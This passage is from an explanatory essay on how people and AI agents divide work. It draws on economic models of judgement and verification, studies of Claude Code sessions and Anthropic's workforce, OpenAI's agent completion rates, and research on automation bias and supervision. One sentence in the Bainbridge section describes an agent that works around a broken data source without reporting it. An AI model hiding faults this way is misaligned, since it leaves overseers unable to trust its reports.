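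Agrawal and colleagues assume that she stays with the present carrier if she knows nothing more. They also assume that *D* is large enough to matter. Noticing a hidden gain makes the gamble worthwhile without a forecast, and noticing a hidden cost makes her stay even when she is sure the new carrier would cope. Her expected payoff is then

$$\begin{aligned}\pi ={}& e\left[\tfrac12\left(\lambda_c\left(\tfrac{\rho}{2}S+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(R+D)+(1-\rho)R\right)+(1-\lambda_c)R\right)+\tfrac12 S\right]\\ &+(1-e)\left[\lambda_g\tfrac{\rho}{2}\left(\tfrac12(R+D)+\tfrac12 r\right)+\left(1-\lambda_g\tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)S\right].\end{aligned}$$

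The first line covers the cases where the program gives a forecast and the second those where it does not. Collecting terms separates the forecast from the two kinds of judgement:

$$\pi = S+\tfrac{e}{2}(R-S)+(1-e)\,\lambda_g\tfrac{\rho}{2}\left(\tfrac{R+D+r}{2}-S\right)+e\,\lambda_c\tfrac{\rho}{4}\left(S-R+D\right).$$

If *S* = 6, *R* = 10, *r* = 0, *D* = 6 and *ρ* = 0.4, a hidden gain raises the good result from 10 to 16 and a hidden cost lowers it to 4. Each occurs one time in five.

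If she exercises no judgement, she switches only when the program tells her the carrier will cope, and expects 6 + 2*e*.

Noticing hidden gains helps only when she has no forecast. She will switch anyway if the program forecasts that the carrier will cope, and the gain will never appear if it forecasts that the carrier will fail. Without a forecast, a hidden gain gives switching an even chance of 16 or 0, which averages 8 and beats staying by 2. Always noticing such gains is therefore worth 0.2 × 2 × (1 − *e*), or 0.4(1 − *e*).

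Noticing hidden costs helps only when the program predicts that the carrier will cope, which happens with probability *e*/2. She then stays and gets 6 instead of 4. Always noticing such costs is therefore worth (*e*/2) × 0.2 × 2, or 0.2*e*. The paper's proof has a factor twice as large for this term, but its payoff equation gives 0.2*e*.

| Chance of a forecast (*e*) | Payoff without judgement | Value of noticing hidden gains | Value of noticing hidden costs | Both together |
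|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 7.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

As forecasts improve, one kind of judgement eventually loses all its value and the other becomes more valuable. The two are worth the same when the program gives a forecast two times in three. In this example, judgement as a whole loses half its value, but that isn't always the case. If a failed switch lost the manager 3 instead of leaving her with 0, the two kinds together would be worth 0.1 + 0.1*e*, which rises as forecasts improve. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for someone equally good at both kinds, their combined value rises whenever the possible loss, *S* − *r*, is more than twice the possible gain, *R* − *S*.

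With a good forecaster, then, the manager should spend her time looking for reasons to refuse the proposals that the software recommends. Reviewing the ones it rejected is rarely worthwhile. This assumes that the safe option is the default. If her default were to switch carriers, noticing hidden costs would matter even without a forecast.

The model has two larger weaknesses. It assumes that human judgement is accurate, which Agrawal and colleagues admit is generous, and that no machine can exercise judgement, which they doubt will remain true. Every time the manager overrules the software, she gives it an example of what she cares about, and after enough examples it can predict her objections. Agrawal and colleagues expected machines to struggle where events are rare, where people keep information private and where workers have reason to mislead the system that will replace them. *Some Simple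 Economics of AGI* (2026) calls people's advantage in steering machines and defining their aims "strictly provisional", because machines keep getting better at measuring what people could once learn only through experience.

### Decisions the machine makes by default

The manager makes too many decisions to think hard about all of them. Agrawal and colleagues extend their model to a manager who chooses which kinds of decision to watch, and who gets worse at noticing hidden costs as she watches more. Where she does not watch, the forecast determines the decision. She still has formal authority, since she could step in, but the machine has real authority, meaning effective control of the decision. Economists had used this distinction for bosses and subordinates who want different things, but here authority passes to a machine with no interests of its own.

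Suppose the program always gives a forecast and the manager faces three kinds of decision equally often. Hidden costs are 6 in packaging decisions, 8 in shift decisions and 14 in carrier decisions. With the other numbers as before, perfect judgement would be worth 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 respectively. Suppose she notices every hidden cost if she watches one kind of decision, 80 per cent if she watches two and 60 per cent if she watches all three.

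| She watches | Value of her judgement |
|---|---|
| Carriers | 1.00 |
| Carriers and shifts | 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 |
| All three | 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 |

She does best by leaving packaging to the machine. At her present level of skill she would improve packaging decisions too, by 0.16, but attending to them would make her worse at the others. An observer who looked only at packaging would see her approve choices she could have improved, and might call her careless.

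If decisions about carriers become twice as common, watching only those is worth 2.0, while watching carriers and shifts is worth 0.8 × 2.4, or 1.92, so she gives up shifts as well. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result that as important decisions become more frequent, people concentrate on fewer kinds and the machine controls more of the rest. Better forecasts can have the same effect, and with these numbers they do whenever she is at least as good at noticing gains as she is at noticing costs.

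A person may also hand a step to the machine because of the steps before and after it, even if she could do that step faster herself. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. She has to check any work the AI hands over, but if the AI does several steps in a row, she checks only the last. Suppose a check takes 30 minutes, a failed attempt means running and checking the work again, and the AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time at fetching and drafting but only 70 per cent at analysis. Using the AI for the analysis alone would take 30 ÷ 0.7, or about 43 minutes, of checking, while she can do it by hand in 40. But if she does, she has to check the fetched data and the draft separately, and the three steps take her about 107 minutes. If the AI does all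 three, she checks only the report, which takes about 53 minutes.

So the analysis goes to the machine even though the person has the comparative advantage in it. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in records of which tasks people already do with AI. Steps done with AI cluster together more than chance would produce. When similar steps appear in different jobs, they are more likely to be done with AI where the neighbouring steps are too. The researchers had to use a language model to put many of the tasks in order, but they found a similar pattern in business processes that practitioners had put in order.

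An analysis involves choices, such as which customers to leave out, and when machines work in a chain, nobody reviews those choices separately. If the manager wants to make one of them herself, she has to have the work pause at that point and accept the delay, as when the orchestrator waited for her to choose a remedy.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

Experiments have found that adding a person can make results worse, which the judgement model rules out by assuming that the person steps in only when it helps. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed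 the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

These experiments mostly predate AI agents and current models, so their average result describes older systems. The pattern behind it may last longer. If people help only on tasks they do better than the machine, each improvement in the machine leaves fewer tasks where a person's second opinion is worth having.

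People seem to trust machines at the wrong moments. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations led people to follow an AI's advice more often without making their joint answers more accurate, especially when the advice was wrong. Designs that made people think before they saw the advice reduced this, but users found them less convenient. The review also covers a 2025 experiment in which 248 people used an AI agent for errands such as booking flights, and both the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well the pair performed.

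Combining people with AI looks better in workplace results, partly because the comparison is different. Garicano cites a study in which AI assistance raised the output of customer-support staff, most of all among the less experienced, but it compared them with the same staff unaided, not with the AI working alone. He also cites payroll data showing that employment of people early in their careers has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. Demand for radiologists and their pay, however, had reached record levels by 2025, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them and a program beat them on some tests by 2017. Garicano attributes this to real scans varying more than test scans and to the need for somebody to be liable.

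People have tested this division of labour longest in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs' advantage, which commentators took as a model for work in general, depended on weaknesses in the chess programs that a person could work around. As the programs improved, people had less and less to correct. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers, the leading players now draw almost every game.

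Chess challenges the idea that people will always add something, but it tests only their ability to forecast. The rules fix what a win is worth, so a player helping a chess program does not decide what matters and can only offer a second forecast of which moves will win. Any experiment that scores answers as right or wrong has the same limit. The manager's choice between money and the packers' evenings has no correct answer to score against, so a person's contribution is much harder to measure, and most of this evidence does not apply to that choice.

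### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would hand over if an AI could do it completely. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.95 for physical health, 1.93 for creative work, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. For mental health tasks, 32 per cent of answers were "none", compared with 10 per cent for travel. Across all tasks, 15 per cent of answers were "all" and 16 per cent were "none".

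Trust was the best predictor of these answers. A person who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted to hand over about 0.47 of a point more, after allowing for the other factors. People who had used AI for the task before, or who expected to save money, also wanted to hand over more. Once Wheeler and colleagues took the other factors into account, neither concern about privacy nor a belief that the task affected one's long-term well-being or identity predicted the answers. The second result is surprising if people guard the decisions that matter most to them.

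Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", with the AI doing much of the work while a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Their counts only partly support this conclusion. Of the written answers they could classify, 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked the AI to do the task itself, with some asking for both. Only 9 per cent explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule. People who wanted no AI in a task never saw the question, so the answers leave out those most determined to keep the work.

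The respondents were also answering about hypothetical agents, and they mostly knew AI well and liked it. People who trust an AI more after using it may hand over more than they now expect to. A study of 844 work tasks that Wheeler and colleagues cite found the same reluctance among employees, who, for nearly half the tasks, wanted more control than experts thought technically necessary.

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who feared that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did a task wanted to hand over less of it. The economic models include this reason only as an exception, if at all. The effect was small, about 0.08 of a point for each step of worry, but it remained after allowing for trust and cost. The survey also offered "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason for refusing, but Wheeler and colleagues do not report how many people chose it. They also cite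 research in which people who published text written by an AI felt less ownership of it.

Some activities are worth doing even when a machine does them better. Millions of people play chess although a phone could beat them, and they would gain nothing by having the phone play in their place. Some decisions are similar. Parents choosing a child's name might welcome a list of suggestions, but if a program predicted their choice and registered it for them, they would lose the chance to choose the name themselves, however accurate the prediction was.

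## How do people and AI agents divide the work today?

The people Wheeler and colleagues questioned were imagining agents that could do a whole task for them, but companies that run AI agents have records of what their customers actually hand over. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes, runs and repairs software. About 235,000 people held these sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

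### Planning and execution

A language model read each session's transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the person or to Claude. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, and execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

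Suppose a lawyer asks Claude for a program that finds contracts with no liability clause. She decides that a clause under an unusual heading still counts, that she wants a list of file names, and that the program is finished when it gives the right answer for 20 contracts she has already read. Claude decides to put scanned contracts in a separate list, so she has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75 per cent. Claude then chooses the programming language, the files, the method of reading headings and the test commands. She makes one of the five execution decisions, or 20 per cent, by telling Claude to work on copies.

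The planning category includes decisions about both aims and methods, so an average of 70 per cent could mean that people set every aim and leave some of the methods to Claude, or that they let Claude decide part of what counts as done. The score also gives every decision the same weight, but if half the lawyer's contracts are scans, Claude's one planning decision matters more than her choice of a list.

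A typical session had about four turns. Each time the person wrote something, Claude took around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and produced about 2,400 words. It took about eight actions per turn when people made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. Even people who left most of the planning to Claude were therefore still checking in fairly often.

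The 70/20 split is an average over seven months in which the work changed. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20 per cent. The researchers' estimate of what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27 per cent. They left out sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, so their share of decisions across all of Claude Code's work is probably below the published figures.

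### What the person has to know

The researchers also had Claude rate how well each person seemed to know the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they state exactly which rules an account reconciliation program must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

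Each message from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Experts also succeeded more often. The strictest measure, verified success, required a model to judge that the person had achieved their goal, plus firm evidence such as passing tests or the person's explicit confirmation. A session was "in trouble" if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts at the same thing.

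| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Gave up with no code written, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

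These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the person worked in software. Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of it.

Training as a programmer made less difference. In sessions that changed any code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software professionals, perhaps because they are good at directing an agent, or just because they are more likely to write that they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

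The evidence linking expertise to success is weaker than it appears in the table, because both ratings come from the same transcript. If a session goes badly, Claude may correct a competent person repeatedly, making them look like a novice. The researchers also could not see whether anyone used the software after the session. They checked the model's labels against automatic records and against a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, but many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

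### A company full of agents

At Anthropic, which uses agents for nearly everything, the human share of the work looks more like supervision. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is based on the company's employment records, software logs, output figures, staff surveys and 17 interviews. Two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic. The others are a professor at MIT's business school and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian.

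Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's agents, including autonomous ones, together worked more hours than its staff for the first time. By August, just the agents that employees directed personally worked six hours for every human hour. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. These figures measure how much work people set in motion, not how much gets done, because an engineer who keeps six agents busy all day produces a ratio of six to one even if the agents do nothing useful.

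The agents also spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce. But waiting time alone is a poor measure of this. If the assistant in Leeds finishes its search at ten in the morning and the woman reads the itinerary at six, it has spent almost the whole session waiting, and she has lost nothing. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) makes a similar objection, that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

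The amount that agents write suggests that people's attention is scarce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (2026) comes from an employee's description of the job. Staff responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10 per cent of employees' sessions with Claude in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. In a staff survey that April, 20 per cent said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026).

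The median Anthropic employee also spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Growth explains part of the increase, because the company tripled in size over that year and hired many people in sales and finance, who may have more meetings. But meeting time also rose by 16 per cent among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

Output per person rose steeply between December 2025 and May 2026. Code changes submitted per engineer grew 5.1-fold, contracts processed per legal employee grew 3.1-fold, and deals closed per salesperson grew 1.7-fold. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not in the same period. The adopters' output rose sharply after they started. However, engineers who choose to adopt a tool early may differ from those who wait, and splitting work into many small changes raises the count even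 if the agent does no more work. Wilmers and colleagues say that more code is not necessarily better, though they saw no sign of falling quality.

### Fewer junior posts

Junior people made up 27 per cent of Anthropic's new technical staff in early 2025 and 9 per cent by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. A smaller share of new hires does not have to mean fewer junior jobs, since the number of juniors hired would have stayed the same if total technical hiring had tripled. Anthropic's technical hiring did keep growing, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

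Other evidence suggests the company did want fewer beginners. Postings for junior jobs have fallen particularly sharply since December 2025. In April, around a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The teams that relied most on Claude had found that it could write code and find bugs, which is much of the work they used to give new recruits. Managers now look for autonomy and judgement ahead of particular technical skills. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in an interview that the "returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. An experienced researcher once needed a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

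This evidence does not separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in such a fast-growing company. It does fit what the coding sessions suggest, since Claude Code mostly carries out plans that somebody else has made, as junior staff mostly did. A longer-term problem is where future senior staff will get their experience.

### How often agents finish alone

Agents can take many actions and still need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without it. The rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia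 artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) give the rates for different kinds of work.

| Work handed to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. At the success rates in the table, agents given equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks from the bottom row would complete 52 per cent of them. If three-quarters were monitoring tasks, the agents would complete about 66 per cent without having improved at anything. Changes in the mix could also hide improvement, because people give harder work to a system they have come to trust. The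 46 per cent is a share of the tasks that someone thought worth delegating, not of all OpenAI's research.

These rates look low compared with benchmark results. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have overestimated the length of the tasks agents can do at work, because they extrapolate from benchmarks. Benchmark tasks must be ones that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real tasks are messier. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle in practice with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

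OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, staff who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people. These answers rely on researchers' memories, and people may tend to remember ideas as their own.

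### Outside the AI companies

Elsewhere, people hand over much less of their work than models could do. In March 2026, Anthropic compared what language models could do with what people were using Claude for. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory handle 94 per cent of the tasks, but actual use covered 33 per cent. Some of the gap arises because the figures leave out the use of other companies' models. The rest suggests that whether people give a model a task depends on more than whether it can do it. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75 per cent of their work, and reached 67 per cent for data-entry keyers, TechInformed reports. The measure gives more weight to tasks that people do for their jobs and leave mostly to Claude.

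In a survey published in June 2026, which Anthropic linked to records of respondents' Claude use, respondents who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to do more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about what that would mean for their pay, job security and sense of meaning.

Firms that have adopted agents describe some of the same changes as Anthropic. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Since all 58 companies were customers, the interviews provide little evidence about firms that tried agents and gave up.

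AI companies differ from these firms in ways that make agents more useful to them. Their staff build the models, get the newest ones first and mostly write software, which an agent can test as it works. The companies can also spend freely on agents. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October would have cost a customer about $2,400 a day. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues caution that much of what Anthropic does could not be copied across the economy.

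The companies also benefit from particular findings. Evidence that agents do a lot of work attracts customers and investors, and the study of Anthropic's workforce came out as the company was preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes the company's interest in presenting the technology as revolutionary. Evidence that people remain essential also helps, because it reassures employees and lawmakers. A finding that people plan while agents execute serves both purposes. Less convenient results, such as the 25 per cent success rate at writing code for running models or the decline in junior hiring, deserve somewhat more trust.

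### What people still do

The people in these studies have five jobs left, and the jobs are changing at different speeds.

| Job | Example | Change as models improved |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims | Deciding which research idea to pursue | Slightly smaller, as agents began to contribute ideas |
| Supplying context | Explaining the exception at the end of the month | Smaller where agents can read the records themselves |
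| Approving | Answering an agent that has stopped to ask | Less for each piece of work, more in total |
| Answering for results | Signing off a contract | No clear change |
| Dealing with other people | Sales calls and job interviews | Larger, to judge by time in meetings |

People's share of carrying out the work has shrunk far more than their share of any of these, and their share of monitoring has begun to shrink too. Sheridan's 1984 diagram gave a human supervisor the job of watching the machines. At OpenAI, agents now complete the task of watching a training run more reliably than any other, and people hear about the run when something goes wrong.

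Much of the context that people used to explain is already in their messages. Many non-technical employees at Anthropic have personal agents that watch their email and calendars, compile to-do lists and tell them what coming meetings are for. For their colleagues, this has made work done in private messages or unrecorded meetings "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", a description quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. People then supply context by working where the agents can see them. They still have to supply knowledge that nobody has written down, like the accountant's exception, which may be one reason experts did so much better in the coding sessions.

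People now approve agents' work less often per task but more often per day, because agents do much more work. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could not finish alone fell from 77 per cent in March to 54 per cent in October, but the company's researchers ran 11 times as many hours of agent work in October as in May. Staff at Anthropic have partly dealt with the load by giving agents some of the checking. Administrative assistants there use agents to review purchase requests, a job that is mostly approval.

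People still handle sales calls and job interviews at Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. The company has reasons for this that have little to do with AI's ability. A customer may want to know who will help when something breaks, and a candidate may want to meet a future colleague.

Of the jobs people keep because they are better at them than AI, choosing aims has lasted longest. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, said people still set priorities, judged ideas and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Two months later the company's researchers were sharing credit for some ideas with Codex, and one told OpenAI they had "no confidence" that the human advantage would last.

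Responsibility is harder to measure, because it is visible mainly when something fails. If the lawyer's program misses a contract with no liability clause, her client will complain to her, even if Claude made four-fifths of the execution decisions. She was the one who told the client that the list was complete.

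## Can people check work they did not do?

The lawyer who told her client the list of contracts was complete had tested Claude's program on 20 contracts she had already read. She trusted it with the others because reading them all would have meant doing the job herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and cockpits more than 40 years ago.

### The operator's two jobs

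*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about plants where automatic equipment controls a continuous industrial process. Operators do whatever designers cannot automate. This usually means watching the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

Taking over is hard because the operator is out of practice. Someone who controls a plant by hand every day makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overcorrects, and the output swings back and forth. After a long spell of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner, yet has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift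 to get that feel, but in an emergency there is no time for this.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

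Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task", even for an operator who never tires. The computer is there because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no good basis for overruling the computer.

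The objection is strongest where checking a decision takes the same ability as making it. The woman in Leeds could not have compared thousands of fares, but she saw at once that the flight landed too late for dinner. Much of the disagreement about whether people can supervise AI is about how many tasks are like hers and how many are like running a chemical plant.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies carry over to AI agents. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault hides it until it can no longer compensate. An agent that works around a broken data source without reporting it hides the fault in the same way. If a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a speed the person can follow, even when others would be more efficient. She also suggested that operators run the plant by hand for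 a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Accepting the answer on the screen

People also miss errors when they are alert and looking straight at them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, a doctor might accept a program's wrong diagnosis, or overlook a tumour because the program did not mark it.

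To measure the bias, researchers have to separate it from ignorance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software for pathologists, describes one method, which is to count the cases in which a person reached the right answer and then changed it after seeing the machine's wrong one.

The bias has persisted with AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Agents tend to deliver finished work, which can take much longer to correct than to approve.

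The size of the effect depends on who is checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace who had no stake in the answers and knew little about the questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. This is encouraging for the lawyer, who knows contracts and is responsible for the result.

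Knowledge doesn't help much, though, if checking is laborious. *Stuck on Suggestions* reviews evidence that automation bias can appear even when people have only one task to do, perhaps because the machine's output is complicated to verify. Findings on time pressure conflict. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from an AI often make people follow its advice too readily, but they can help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review that traced both complacency and automation bias to how people ration their attention. If that is right, making checks easier will do more good than telling people to be careful.

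### A model of the cost of checking

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build an economic theory on the cost of checking in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that machines will soon do far more work than people can verify, and that verification will then limit what the economy gains from AI. Their model compares two costs for each task *i*:

$$c_A(i)=\frac{\mathcal H_i}{K_C\,(A+K_{IP})},\qquad c_H(i)=\frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}.$$

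The first is the cost to automate, which rises with the amount of information the task involves, $\mathcal H_i$, and falls with computing power $K_C$, public knowledge $A$ and a firm's private data $K_{IP}$. In the core version of the model, each task has an index $i$ from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest), and this cost is $i/K_C$.

The second is the cost to verify. It rises with the checker's wage $w$ and with $t_{fb}$, the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for an error a compiler catches and years for an investment. The cost falls as the checker's experience $S_{nm}$ grows, because an expert can often foresee how the work will turn out. Catalini, Hui and Wu multiply the whole wait by the wage, reasoning that whoever approves the work remains answerable until the outcome is known.

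A firm uses a machine when $c_A$ is below the wage, and can afford a check when $c_H$ is below *B*, the most it is willing to pay for one. These two conditions give four zones. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Checking costs less than *B* | Checking costs *B* or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine costs less than *w*** | Safe industrial zone: code that must pass a known test | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year company strategy |
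| **Machine costs *w* or more** | Human artisan zone: fitting a staircase | Pure tacit zone: rebuilding trust between two departments |

Adding up the tasks gives the share that machines do more cheaply, the share that people can afford to check, and the share that meets both conditions:

$$m_A=\int_0^1\mathbb 1[c_A(i)<w]\,di,\quad m_H=\int_0^1\mathbb 1[c_H(i)<B]\,di,\quad s_v=\int_0^1\mathbb 1[c_A(i)<w\ \text{and}\ c_H(i)<B]\,di.$$

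In the core model, the share of tasks that machines can cheaply do is $m_A=\min(1,wK_C)$, so enough computing power brings every task within their reach. More computing power does not raise $m_H$, the share that people can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the difference, $\Delta m=m_A-m_H$, the measurability gap. They acknowledge that the gap can be negative even when some machine work goes unchecked. Suppose machines can cheaply do 30 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 per cent, but only 10 per cent are in both groups. The gap is minus 20 points, yet machines are doing 20 per cent of all tasks unchecked.

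Two more formulas turn these shares into amounts of work:

$$L_m=T_m+s_vL_a,\qquad X_A=(1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a.$$

$L_a$ is the work agents do, and $s_v$ now means the share of it that people can verify. Only the verified part is added to human work, $T_m$, in the economy's useful total, $L_m$. The harmful remainder, $X_A$, looks like good work at first. It depends on $\tau$, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely agents do what people want.

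### Ten times the output

Suppose a firm that handles the legal side of house sales has AI agents summarise title deeds. They write 100 summaries a week. A solicitor spends 15 minutes checking each one against its deed, which fills the 25 hours a week she has for checking. One summary in 20 leaves out something important, such as a neighbour's right of way, and she catches all of these omissions. A year later the agents write 1,000 summaries a week, but she still has only 25 hours to check them.

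| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries written (*L*<sub>a</sub>) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hours needed to check them all | 25 | 250 |
| Share checked (*s*<sub>v</sub>) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Checked summaries (*s*<sub>v</sub>*L*<sub>a</sub>) | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty summaries that reach buyers (*X*<sub>A</sub>, with *τ* = 0.95) | 0 | 45 |

Output has grown tenfold, but the amount of verified output has not grown. To look at every summary, the reviewer could spend only 90 seconds on each.

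In the model, the 900 unchecked summaries add nothing useful, although 855 of them are correct. Whether that is fair depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct summary is worth £20 and a faulty one does £1,000 of harm, releasing an unchecked summary loses 0.05 × £1,000 − 0.95 × £20, or £31 on average. If a faulty one does only £100 of harm, releasing an unchecked summary gains £14 on average. The break-even point is £380 of harm. The harm from mistakes in plenty of everyday work falls well below this kind of threshold, and people are right to release such work unchecked.

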